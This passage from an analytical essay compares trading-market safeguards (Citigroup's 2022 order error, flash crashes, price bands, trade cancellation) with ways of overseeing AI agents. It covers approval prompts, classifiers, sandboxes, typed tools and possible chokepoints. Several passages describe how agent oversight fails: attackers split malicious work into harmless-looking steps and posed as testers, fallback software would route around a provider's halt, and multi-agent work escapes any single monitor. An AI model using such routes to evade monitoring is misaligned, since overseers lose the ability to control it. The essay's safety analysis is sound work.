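| Citigroup sold the shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The fixed limits, which traders couldn't override, blocked any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, and this stopped more than half of the basket by value. But the $2 billion limit was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which was about $166,000, so it was too high to catch a modest mistake. London also had no fixed limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and a $4 billion limit like New York's would have stopped all 349 orders. Citigroup added that limit in London eleven days after the error.

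The warnings did not stop the trader. A single window listed 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, also investigated. Its *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of the messages as fixed blocks, and the trader dismissed the rest with one click. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, showed only that the system couldn't find the value. A final window did show a total of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, but the trader clicked "OK".

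The orders then went to a program designed to sell them gradually over the day, which limited how much it could sell before somebody noticed. Message-rate limits triggered 226 suspensions, but a control on price moves stopped only eight orders. Citigroup had loosened that control from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and hadn't reviewed it since.

The people who were supposed to monitor the orders didn't stop them either. The usual team was on leave. The desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders, even as its staff searched the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

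The trader found the mistake at 09:07, eleven minutes after submitting the basket, because a report of the desk's overall position showed a large and growing bet on falling prices. Cancelling everything took until 09:10. By then, Citigroup had sold about 24 times as much as the trader intended, and it lost $48 million. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

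Automatic controls blocked or suspended $418 billion of the $444 billion. The steps that relied on a person to read a warning or respond to an alert did not stop any orders. This is one incident, but it supports the view that automatic limits can work better than approval prompts when the action consists of entering a few numbers in a form. The limits still depend on somebody choosing sensible values, and Citigroup's regulators had repeatedly criticised its trading controls. A person eventually caught the error by looking at the overall position rather than at the orders.

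### What a single order doesn't reveal

An order can pass or fail a limit for reasons unrelated to whether it is harmful. The PRA describes an earlier incident at Citigroup, in May 2018. A client was moving 3,516,027 shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell that number at the closing price. The two orders should have cancelled each other out, but the exchange rejected both because each exceeded its limit of €20 million per order.

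Staff resubmitted part of the purchase, but they didn't notice until after the closing auction that the exchange had also rejected the sale. The firm's monitoring system did not link the two orders. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. None of the fields in the purchase order showed that it was harmless only if the sale also went through.

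Order fields also don't record a trader's intent. The FCA combines data from many firms to look for insider dealing and manipulation. In 2022 it fined the same Citigroup arm about £12.6 million for weaknesses in its own surveillance. Pre-trade checks replaced human review only for questions that can be answered from an order's fields and some running totals.

### Commands and emails

Many of a general AI agent's actions have no such fields. An agent with a command line types instructions to a computer, and an instruction that clears out temporary files can delete a company's accounts if given a different file name. An agent with an email account can write anything to anyone.

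A share order is easy to check because each part has a fixed meaning. A 500 in the size field always means 500 shares, but in an email it could be a price, a room number or a dose of medicine, so any useful check on an email has to interpret the text. The difficulty isn't length, since a destructive command can be shorter than a share order.

The effect of an action can also depend on facts that don't appear in it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of a command that uploads code, which is routine if the code goes to a team's private store but a leak if the store is public.

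Agents are moving further towards such open-ended tools. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute studied 177,436 publicly available tools that developers had made for AI agents. General-purpose tools, such as those for controlling a browser or running any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, and most of these tools are for software development, so the pattern may differ for other kinds of work.

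Stein argues that narrow tools are easier to govern. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and clear risks, but a browser can download either a necessary file or malware. About 86% of the published tools were narrow, but developers download the general ones disproportionately often, presumably because one browser can do the work of many narrow tools.

### How often people review agents' actions

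Without simple limits, companies still use a lot of human review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

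These figures are only partly reassuring. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. Some of the actions were probably tests. A person can also be involved without reviewing each action. And 0.8% of a million actions is 8,000 that nobody can undo, such as emails to customers.

Human involvement also fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, which tend to have more steps to approve. Similarly, people let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, run without approval prompts more often as they gain experience with it. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes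 this as a sign that they were still supervising it, by watching for problems instead of approving each step.

Newer data suggest that approval prompts were not a strong safeguard anyway. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. To test how much people notice, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers programming work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

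The testers worked in a practice environment, so they may have been less careful than programmers whose own files were at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of the prompts with an automatic check. But it seems unlikely that more caution alone would close the gap between the testers and the AI classifier, which reads each proposed action and decides whether to allow it. In the same experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic made it the default for many Claude Code users that month, and in October announced that it was extending the classifier to most of its apps.

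People seem to pay more attention when there is more to think about. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach, but one plan is at least a realistic amount for a person to read.

Like pre-trade checks, the classifier is a substitute for per-decision review. But while a $1 million size limit always blocks an order correctly valued at $2 million, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment because it has to judge what a command will do. It can also be inconsistent. Cursor, which makes another programming agent, tested its own classifier by giving it the same case repeatedly. A split result, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, usually meant that the written policy was too vague. Anthropic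 still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Giving agents a shorter form

The alternative to judging open-ended actions is to limit agents to something closer to an order form, as with the invoice agent. It is unclear how much useful work they could still do.

A spending cap is the simplest way to limit what an agent can do. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents that make payments, notes that a loose cap permits large unauthorised payments and a tight one blocks legitimate ones. A travel-booking agent with a cap of $800 per flight can't book the only available seat if it costs $850, but it can book a $700 flight to the wrong city. The review recommends permissions that cover one narrow task instead of standing access to an account. Narrow permissions reduce the possible damage, but somebody has to define them for every new task.

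Permission lists are more flexible, and they work well for commands that do one thing. But many programmers want their agent to write and run programs, and permission to run any program allows almost everything a computer can do. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had allowed every command, and another 43% had rules so broad that they had nearly the same effect.

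Companies can instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can reach only chosen files and services. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

Typed tools come closest to an order form. The agent gets a fixed set of tools instead of a command line, and each tool accepts only certain kinds of input. A refund tool might take an order number and an amount. Software can then compare the amount with a limit, or check that the order belongs to the customer asking for the refund.

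*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policy into fixed checks on tools like these. An AI model drafts the rules, and conventional software tests them before use. The tests were essential. One policy instruction was to authenticate customers before any action, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication, so the agent could never have started work. The software repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a shop.

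In simulated airline customer service, the finished checks cut the share of changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. They also made the agent more likely to complete the same task several times in a row. So narrowing an agent's actions doesn't always make it less useful, at least when many of the blocked actions would have been mistakes.

The results in a simulated bank were less favourable. With no attacker present, the agent completed 79.2% of ordinary tasks without checks and 70.8% with them. There were only 16 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. But one failure resulted from the checks themselves, which allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill, the checks blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, as is usually the case with a new supplier.

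Other systems had costs as well:

| System | Ordinary tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, simulated bank | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Progent, same bank, tested by Yu and colleagues | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| Progent, its developers' own broader test | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL, its developers' main result | 84% | 77% |

Progent writes a new set of permissions for each task, and Yu and colleagues found that these were sometimes too narrow for the task. CaMeL tracks where data came from and what the agent may do with it. It lowered the agent's score on ordinary work by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Each system made the agent somewhat less useful for ordinary work, but the percentages come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

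### Proving that an action is allowed

*Type-Checked Compliance* proposes a stricter version for financial agents. Compliance staff write a rule in English, such as a ban on trades worth more than 10% of the firm's available daily capital. An AI model translates the rule into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. When the agent proposes a trade, the system puts the trade's details into the rule and allows the trade only if Lean can verify that it complies. With $100 million available, the system would allow a $9 million trade but block an $11 million one.

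For a rule this simple, an ordinary size limit would give the same answers. Proof is more valuable when a rule has to hold over many actions. *Tether* (2026) describes a way to prove that a policy prevents a bad outcome whatever sequence of actions an agent attempts:

for every sequence of actions a, exec(S₀, a) is not a bad state

Here S₀ is the starting state and exec(S₀, a) is the state the system reaches when the policy is applied to each action in turn. A bad state might be one in which secret data has reached the agent. The proof shows that the starting state is safe and that no permitted action leads from a safe state to a bad one, so a sequence of permitted actions is safe at any length. Checks on single actions can miss harm that results from a combination of actions, and the proof removes that weakness. But it covers only the outcomes that somebody has defined as bad, and *Tether*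 concedes that writing a realistic policy can be tedious and error-prone.

*Type-Checked Compliance* proposes a design and a plan for introducing it, but doesn't measure how much useful work the limits would prevent. The plan sensibly begins with a trial in which the system judges actions without blocking them, so that people can compare its decisions with their own. The main weakness the paper identifies is the translation of rules from English into Lean. If the AI model mistranslates a rule, Lean will still check trades correctly, but against the mistranslated version.

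The rule's inputs can also be wrong. The paper's example of a proposed trade is a market order for 50,000 Apple shares. The order contains no price, so the system would need one from elsewhere to calculate the trade's value. On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's system also took a price from elsewhere, and used −1. At that price, 58 million units of the index have a negative value, which is within any limit, so the proof would have succeeded.

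## Exchanges and brokers as chokepoints

Even a correct limit does nothing if a program can send its orders by another route. In share trading it can't, because every order has to pass through a broker or an exchange. Either can refuse a single order, and an exchange can also halt trading for everyone. Firms may have felt able to stop reviewing orders because somebody could always refuse a bad one or stop the market. If the power to halt was essential, markets where nobody has it should have done noticeably worse.

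### Price bands and market-wide halts

US shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, with no single chokepoint, so a halt works only because all of them follow the same rules. The rule for individual shares, called limit up-limit down, dates from 2013. Nobody may trade a large company's shares at more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies the limit is 10%, and shares that cost $3 or less have wider limits. The limits for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

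A large company's share with an average price of $40 has bands at $38 and $42. If the price falls until sellers are offering shares at $38, and buyers don't accept those offers within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes, and all other venues must stop too. In a slow decline the average falls along with the price, so a share can lose 30% in a day without a pause.

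A second rule halts trading across the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls far enough below its previous close. According to FIA (2025), the futures industry's trade association, a fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes in shares and for 10 minutes in index futures, which are contracts that gain or lose value with the index. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold.

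Futures exchanges also have shorter pauses for sudden price moves. Traders can still enter orders during a pause, but the exchange doesn't match them until the pause ends. The pauses are meant for obvious errors, large aggressive orders and self-reinforcing price moves, according to FIA's *Best Practices for Exchange Volatility Control Mechanisms* (2023).

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US shares had no price bands, and a market-wide halt would begin only if the market fell 10%. The official account of that afternoon is a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

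Worries about European debt had already pushed prices down. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If panic among other traders raised that volume from 10,000 contracts to 50,000, the program's target would rise from about 900 contracts to about 4,500.

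High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts, but such firms rarely hold large positions for long. At 2:41 they began to sell, often to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading increased the volume, which determined how fast the fund sold. Meanwhile other buyers were leaving, and by 2:45:28 the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level. The price had fallen by more than 5% in under five minutes.

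Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of CME, which owned the futures exchange, described the last moments of the fall to the Senate's banking committee. Several traders sold 1,100 contracts within about half a second, pushing the price down by 12.75 points, or more than 1%. That triggered an automatic pause designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are orders to sell once the price falls to a set level. Trading resumed after five seconds, and the price soon began to rise.

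Individual shares were still falling. Many trading firms' programs had shut themselves off, and staff were deciding whether to restart them. With few real bids left, some sell orders were filled at one cent against placeholder bids, which market makers had posted only to meet their duty to quote a price. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, briefly fell from about $40 to one cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares under its own rules, but other exchanges didn't have to do the same. Most prices had recovered by about 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

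Regulators responded with a rule that applied on every exchange. It paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). The price bands later replaced this rule.

### Disputes about the cause and the pause

The official report did not settle what caused the crash. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, said in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was no one culprit and that the market was already nervous and short of buyers when the fund's sale sent it into shock. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, found many impressive graphs in the official report but few convincing explanations.

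CME replied that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading. By the official count, the fund sold about 35,000 of them before the pause and the other 40,000 as prices recovered. A large sale can't be the whole explanation if the market absorbed more than half of it while rising. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing E-minis on that day and others. He pleaded guilty the next year. But he had switched off his main spoofing program shortly before the steepest part of the fall, and some economists doubt that his spoofing caused the crash.

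The main evidence that the pause helped is its timing. Buy orders had almost vanished, and five seconds was long enough for trading programs to post new ones. In a letter to the SEC, CME described its markets as "a moderating influence" that day, though it was defending its own systems. The price might have turned a moment later anyway, because buyers were evidently willing to return at low prices. The pause covered only futures, and Accenture's share price fell to a cent more than two minutes after the pause ended.

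The pause probably shortened the fall in futures, but it doesn't explain why firms had stopped reviewing orders. Programs already did much of the trading in US shares by May 2010, and regulators introduced the first pauses for individual shares across all exchanges the following month, after that review had ended.

### More than a thousand pauses on 24 August 2015

The new pauses had their hardest early test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese markets. The SEC counted 1,278 pauses that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange), an average of more than three each.

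To see how a safeguard can disrupt such a fund, suppose each of its shares represents one share in each of ten companies, each priced at $10. The fund's share should trade at about $100. If it drops to $97, a market maker can buy it, sell the ten companies' shares for $100 and keep the $3 difference. The buying pushes the fund's price back up.

On 24 August, safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off kept nearly half of the shares that these funds held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. If four of the ten companies in the example had no price, and each might open between $7 and $10, the fund's share could be worth from $88 to $100. A cautious market maker would bid less than $88 or not bid at all. The fund's price would then fall until it triggered a pause in the fund's own trading.

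One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell as much as 26% that morning, while the index was down about 5%. Price bands can also slow the recovery, because they apply in both directions. After a fall of 26%, a fund has to rise 35% to return to its starting price, and the bands allow this only in steps.

The delayed openings don't explain all of the day's volatility. InvestmentNews notes that a fund tracking Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq-listed share opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pauses. But the day still shows that a halt in one asset can make another harder to price.

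The exchanges have since changed how trading restarts. Other venues now wait for the listing exchange to reopen a paused share, and that exchange can extend the pause if buy and sell orders remain badly out of balance. However, in an FCA analysis of UK trading halts, which Markets Media published, price volatility spiked again in the minute after continuous trading resumed.

### Markets that nobody can halt

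Several large markets have no body that can stop all trading. Three sudden moves in such markets give a rough version of the removal test:

| Episode | Size of the move | Controls present | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | The ten-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points in about six minutes | Circuit breakers for futures, but none on the platforms that traded the bonds | Yields rose most of the way back within five minutes, with no halt |
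| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Nearly 10% against the dollar in about 40 seconds | An automatic pause in futures, but no common halt for currency trading | Most of the fall reversed within ten minutes |
| Crypto, 10 October 2025 | Bitcoin fell about 14%, and many smaller tokens fell by more than half | Each exchange's own limits and automatic sales | Bitcoin regained part of its loss within hours, but many traders had lost their whole stake |

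The best account of the first episode is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), in which staff from five public bodies jointly found no single cause. Orders waiting to trade in ten-year bonds shrank to about a fifth of their usual amount for that time of day. Banks quoted worse prices and at times stopped offering bonds for sale. The automated trading firms offered smaller amounts but kept quoting, so the price moved without large gaps and the platforms didn't cancel any trades.

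A trading halt like those used for shares would not have helped, because a fall of 0.16 percentage points in the ten-year yield is a price rise of about 1.4%, well inside a 5% band. The turn at 9:39 coincided with the appearance of some large sell orders that others had placed earlier. Futures traders can see only the ten best price levels on each side, and these orders came into view as the price rose.

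*The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) compares sterling's fall with the orders visible on one trading platform. Those orders would normally have moved the price by 1% to 2.9%, enough to explain the first 1.8% of the fall but not the rest. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* attributes part of the fall to banks and other dealers withdrawing from the market.

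The futures pause may have been one reason dealers left. Some dealers probably use the futures price to help set their quotes for the currency itself, and the pause removed that price while the selling continued. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), quoted in The Independent, thought that the halt in futures and the lack of orders on the main currency platform encouraged dealers who relied on data from these two sources to withdraw. Noss and colleagues mention the same possibility but say it is difficult to know how much weight to give it.

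An automatic pause in futures may therefore have helped in 2010 and done harm in 2016. Changes in US share prices usually appear first in the E-mini, so the 2010 pause stopped the market that others followed. Most sterling trading happens outside the futures exchange, and it continued in 2016 without the exchange's prices.

In crypto, each exchange can halt trading only for its own customers. The crash began on a Friday after the US share market had closed, when President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders were using borrowed money. A trader who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of Bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls 10%, so the exchange automatically sells the position before that happens. Each sale pushes the price down further and can trigger the next. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a day, according to the data company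 CoinGlass.

Binance made this worse by valuing its customers' collateral at its own exchange's prices. A token designed to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere, so Binance closed positions that would otherwise have stayed open. It later paid about $283 million in compensation.

None of these episodes isolates the effect of lacking the power to halt trading. Investors tend to buy Treasuries when they are nervous, and prices rose suddenly that day. Sterling fell just after midnight in London, when few dealers were at work, and BIS's *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) places significant weight on the time of day. Crypto traders had borrowed heavily and were reacting to real news. Any of these differences could matter more than the missing power to halt.

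Even so, the Treasury and sterling episodes are evidence that people don't need to review every decision, even when nobody can halt the whole market. Programs trade Treasuries and sterling at high speed, both markets recovered within minutes, and regulators didn't respond by requiring people to approve orders. The evidence from crypto is less favourable, although heavy borrowing could explain much of the damage.

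The episodes don't show whether the power to refuse a single order matters, because all three markets still had it. Treasury platforms had some automatic limits, banks limit how much currency a client can trade on credit, and a crypto exchange rejects an order if the customer lacks the collateral. The power to refuse orders is more likely than the other power to have replaced human review.

### Who could refuse or halt an AI agent

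A general AI agent has no broker, but several kinds of company handle part of what it does:

| Possible chokepoint | What it sees | What it can stop | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | What the model receives and produces | A single request or a customer's access | Models that people run privately, and agents that switch providers |
| Cloud host | Accounts, computing use and network traffic, but usually not the purpose of the work | The machines it rents out | Companies' own machines and other hosts |
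| Payment network | Payer, payee and amount | A payment, within seconds | Actions that cost nothing, and payments by other routes |
| Large platform, such as an email service or marketplace | Activity on its own service | Messages, listings and accounts | Activity elsewhere, and agents that pass for people |

Model providers see the most. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the targets. But the attackers had split the work into harmless-looking steps and posed as security testers, and they broke into a few of the organisations before Anthropic stopped them. A provider can refuse any request, but that helps little if it can't tell which requests are harmful.

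A halt by one provider is also easy to get around. Many companies' software switches to a second provider when the first is unavailable. If the first provider halted a company's agents for safety reasons, this software would treat the halt as an outage and switch the agents to the second provider's model. Share trading had the same weakness until regulators made every venue stop together. AI providers have no such rule, and even if they did, it wouldn't cover people running downloaded models on their own computers.

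Cloud hosts can shut down many services, but they can't easily stop an agent without also stopping other software. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one group of Amazon's data centres disrupted banks, games and messaging apps for much of the day. A host that shut down a customer's machines to stop an agent might also shut down that customer's website and payroll.

Payment networks are the closest match to a broker. A payment has an amount and a payee, and the network can decline it before any money moves. This check would work well against an agent that overspends, but it wouldn't cover actions that involve no payment, such as deleting a file.

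Platforms have to recognise an agent before they can apply special rules to it. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary web browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. A stock exchange doesn't have this problem, because every order arrives through a member firm it has already approved.

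Work is even harder to follow when it is divided among several agents. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, four agents produce a financial report. One coordinates the work, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. If each agent used a different provider's model, no provider would see the whole job.

Inside a company, an agent can change records or delete a database without contacting any outside platform or payment network. The nearest thing to a broker there is the harness, which Reid and colleagues describe as the software that turns a model's outputs into actions. The harness can block an action or hold it until a person approves it. But it usually belongs to whoever runs the agent, whereas a broker is a separate firm with its own legal duty to check its clients' orders. The harness may also fail to detect some of the agent's actions.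 If it lets an agent run a program that sends 1,000 emails, it may detect only the action of starting the program.

A chokepoint also needs enough information to judge the action it could block. Suppose an agent is about to email a patient's medical records to the wrong person. The model provider and the email service may be able to read the message, but neither knows who is supposed to receive it. The patient's clinic does know, so it is in the best position to refuse. In trading, a broker can judge an order's size from the order and its own records, but for much of what agents do, an outside body that could refuse would have to ask the agent's owner what is allowed.

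### Pausing work that has no price

Share prices react to almost any kind of trouble, so an exchange can use one number to decide when to pause, but there is no such number for agents' work. The circuit breakers that the DeepMind team proposes would respond to surges in activity, which can be harmless. A shop's agents might handle ten times their usual number of messages during a sale, and a breaker that stopped them would do more harm than good. Complaints and failed tasks are more direct signs of harm, but they arrive late. If an agent gave 300 customers the wrong refund on Monday, most of them might not notice until Thursday.

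A pause in trading also gives buyers time to arrive, and they come because they expect a profit. Nobody profits from correcting an agent's bad emails, so pausing agents helps only if the company has staff ready to investigate. In 2010, a five-second pause was enough for trading programs to post new orders, but people would need hours to work out what thousands of agents had been doing.

During those hours, a partial pause could cause the same kind of trouble as in August 2015. If a shop paused the agent that updates its stock records but not the agents that take orders, customers would keep buying items that had sold out. Stopping all the agents would prevent this but could leave other work half done. Brunnermeier objects to switching off trading programs for the same reason.

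During some pauses, futures exchanges accept orders but hold them, and this kind of pause may suit agents better. A company could let its agents read documents and draft emails and payments while its software held back anything that would leave the company. A futures exchange can match thousands of waiting orders at a single price when it reopens, but the company would have to decide which of the waiting emails and payments were still safe to send.

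## Fast results and reversible trades

Firms may have stopped reviewing orders partly because bad trades showed up quickly and somebody could undo them. Even after both sides of a share trade know the price, the exchange can cancel it fairly easily until shares and money change hands. Emails have no such stage. A company can stop an email that its software is still holding, but it can't take back one that a customer has read.

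### Three kinds of speed

"Rapid settlement" can refer to any of three stages of a trade:

| Stage | What happens | Time for a US share |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The exchange matches a buyer with a seller | Well under a thousandth of a second |
| Knowledge of the result | The firm's software values the new holding at the market price | Almost at once |
| Legal settlement | Shares and money change hands | One business day later, since May 2024 |

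By 2009 Nasdaq took an average of 294 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process an order, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Fast execution makes oversight harder, because a faulty program that sends an order every millisecond sends 60,000 in a minute. But losses also show up quickly, so a loss limit can stop the program early. Slow settlement makes oversight easier too, because it leaves time to cancel trades.

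### How an exchange cancels a trade

Between execution and settlement, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so neither side has to worry that the other will go bankrupt before then. It also nets each firm's trades. A firm that buys 10,000 shares of a company and sells 9,000 on the same day receives only 1,000. If the exchange then cancels a purchase of 2,000, the clearing house recalculates and the firm has to deliver 1,000 shares instead, so nobody has to recover shares from someone who has already resold them.

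A firm could fail before it pays for a trade, so the clearing house demands collateral. It demanded substantially more on the morning after the 2010 crash. This risk is one reason that US regulators cut the wait for payment, which was three business days in 2010, to two in 2017 and one in 2024.

Exchanges can cancel only "clearly erroneous" trades, so a firm can't have a purchase cancelled just because it regrets it. BNN Bloomberg quotes the New York Stock Exchange's (NYSE's) definition, which covers an obvious error in a term such as the price or the number of shares.

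After the crash of 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 shares and funds. They cancelled a trade only if its price was at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40 pm, and they chose that threshold after the event. For ordinary errors in one or a few shares, they typically used a threshold of 10% to 20%. If a share had been trading at $40, they cancelled a sale at $15.90 but let one at $16.10 stand. The first seller got the shares back, and the second lost nearly $24 a share.

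The cancelled trades were equivalent to less than 0.3% of all trades in the worst 20 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many more trades stood despite badly depressed prices.

### The opening failure of 24 January 2023

NYSE normally opens each day with an auction for each stock, which matches buy and sell orders at a single price. On 24 January 2023 it skipped the auction for 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) traces this to the previous evening, when staff turned on a backup system for maintenance and then sent the shutdown commands to the wrong system. An automatic check failed, but staff marked it as resolved without fully investigating it. Messages from the backup later led the main system to treat the auctions as already done.

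At 9:30, trading began with whatever orders were left. One company's share price swung more than 27% within milliseconds. The first trade in each share also set its price bands, so a bad first price put the bands in the wrong place, and trading in 84 securities soon paused.

Prices showed almost at once that something was wrong, but at 9:48 the exchange announced that its status was normal. Staff took 39 minutes, until about 10:09, to discover that some auctions had not happened, and at 10:53 they still didn't know how many. If the trades had become final within seconds, the discovery would have come too late to cancel them.

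NYSE cancelled about 4,341 trades in 251 securities, according to its statement reproduced in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023). These trades took place before the price bands arrived, at prices further from a reference price than the bands normally allow. The exchange did not cancel some of them until the next day. Shares took two business days to settle then, but under today's one-day rule those trades would have been due to settle on the day they were cancelled.

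Other bad trades were not cancelled, and NYSE paid its member firms more than $5.77 million for trading losses. It also agreed to a $9 million penalty. It now checks that each auction has taken place, and staff need a second person's approval to override a failed check.

### What cancellation doesn't repair

Cancelling a trade does not undo the later trades a firm made because of it. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $15 during a crash and sells them at $30 as the price recovers to $40, making $15,000. If the exchange then cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold 1,000 shares it doesn't own, and it loses $10,000 buying them at $40. A firm that hedged its purchase by selling index futures would have a similar problem, because it would still hold the hedge but not the shares. Gary DeWaal, a lawyer at Katten, made this point after the NYSE failure.

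Firms that expect such cancellations may stay out of the market during a crash, when it most needs buyers. The final official report on the 2010 crash, which Benzinga quotes, found that uncertainty about which trades will stand can make firms less willing to trade.

Firms could stop reviewing orders probably more because they learn of losses quickly than because trades can be cancelled. A firm that sees its losses quickly can stop a program whether or not anyone cancels the earlier trades. Exchanges cancelled only about 118 trades a day in the five weeks before the 2010 crash, and most of Knight Capital's faulty trades stood in 2012.

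### Blockchain trades that nobody can cancel

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. On many blockchain trading services, executing a trade also transfers the tokens. There is no clearing house, and no exchange official can cancel the trade afterwards. This makes blockchains useful for studying what happens when slow settlement is removed.

On 12 March 2026 a user of Aave, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, swapped $50.4 million of dollar-linked tokens for Aave tokens worth about $36,000. The blockchain confirmed the swap within 30 seconds, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Aave user swaps $50 million in USDT into $36,000* (2026). The last step of the trade went through a pool that held only about $73,000. Pools of this type hold equal values of two tokens, so the user could have received at most about $36,500 of Aave tokens from it.

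A person had approved this trade. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems after $50 million DeFi swap* (2026) reports that the user had ticked a box accepting a warning about the price. CoW Swap, the service that arranged the trade, said an outdated limit in its software had rejected better offers, though the user would have lost about 90% of the money even with those. One company that assembles Ethereum's blocks gained about $34 million from the trade, and a trading bot about $9.9 million.

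The only refund offered was Aave's fee of $110,368, or about 0.2% of the loss. A stock exchange could have cancelled a trade at such a price, though its price bands would probably have stopped the trade first. Aave has since added a check that blocks swaps expected to move the price by more than 25%, unless the user turns it off. Because this check was missing, the case is an imperfect test of slow settlement, but it still illustrates that trades nobody can cancel need better checks beforehand.

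Compensation is another substitute for reversing a trade. Two days earlier, an automatic program on Aave had set one token's price about 2.85% too low. According to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem*, this triggered about $26.6 million of forced sales. TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed refunding the owners of the 34 affected accounts 512.19 ether, Ethereum's currency, from Aave's common funds. The forced sales would stand, but the owners would recover their losses. This is possible when the loss can be measured in money and somebody has enough to cover it.

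Programs trade on blockchains without a person reviewing each order, even though nobody can cancel the trades. So it seems people can stop reviewing each decision even without slow settlement, though slow settlement makes some mistakes much cheaper.

### How agents' mistakes surface

For a general AI agent, how soon a mistake shows and how easily somebody can undo it vary from one action to the next:

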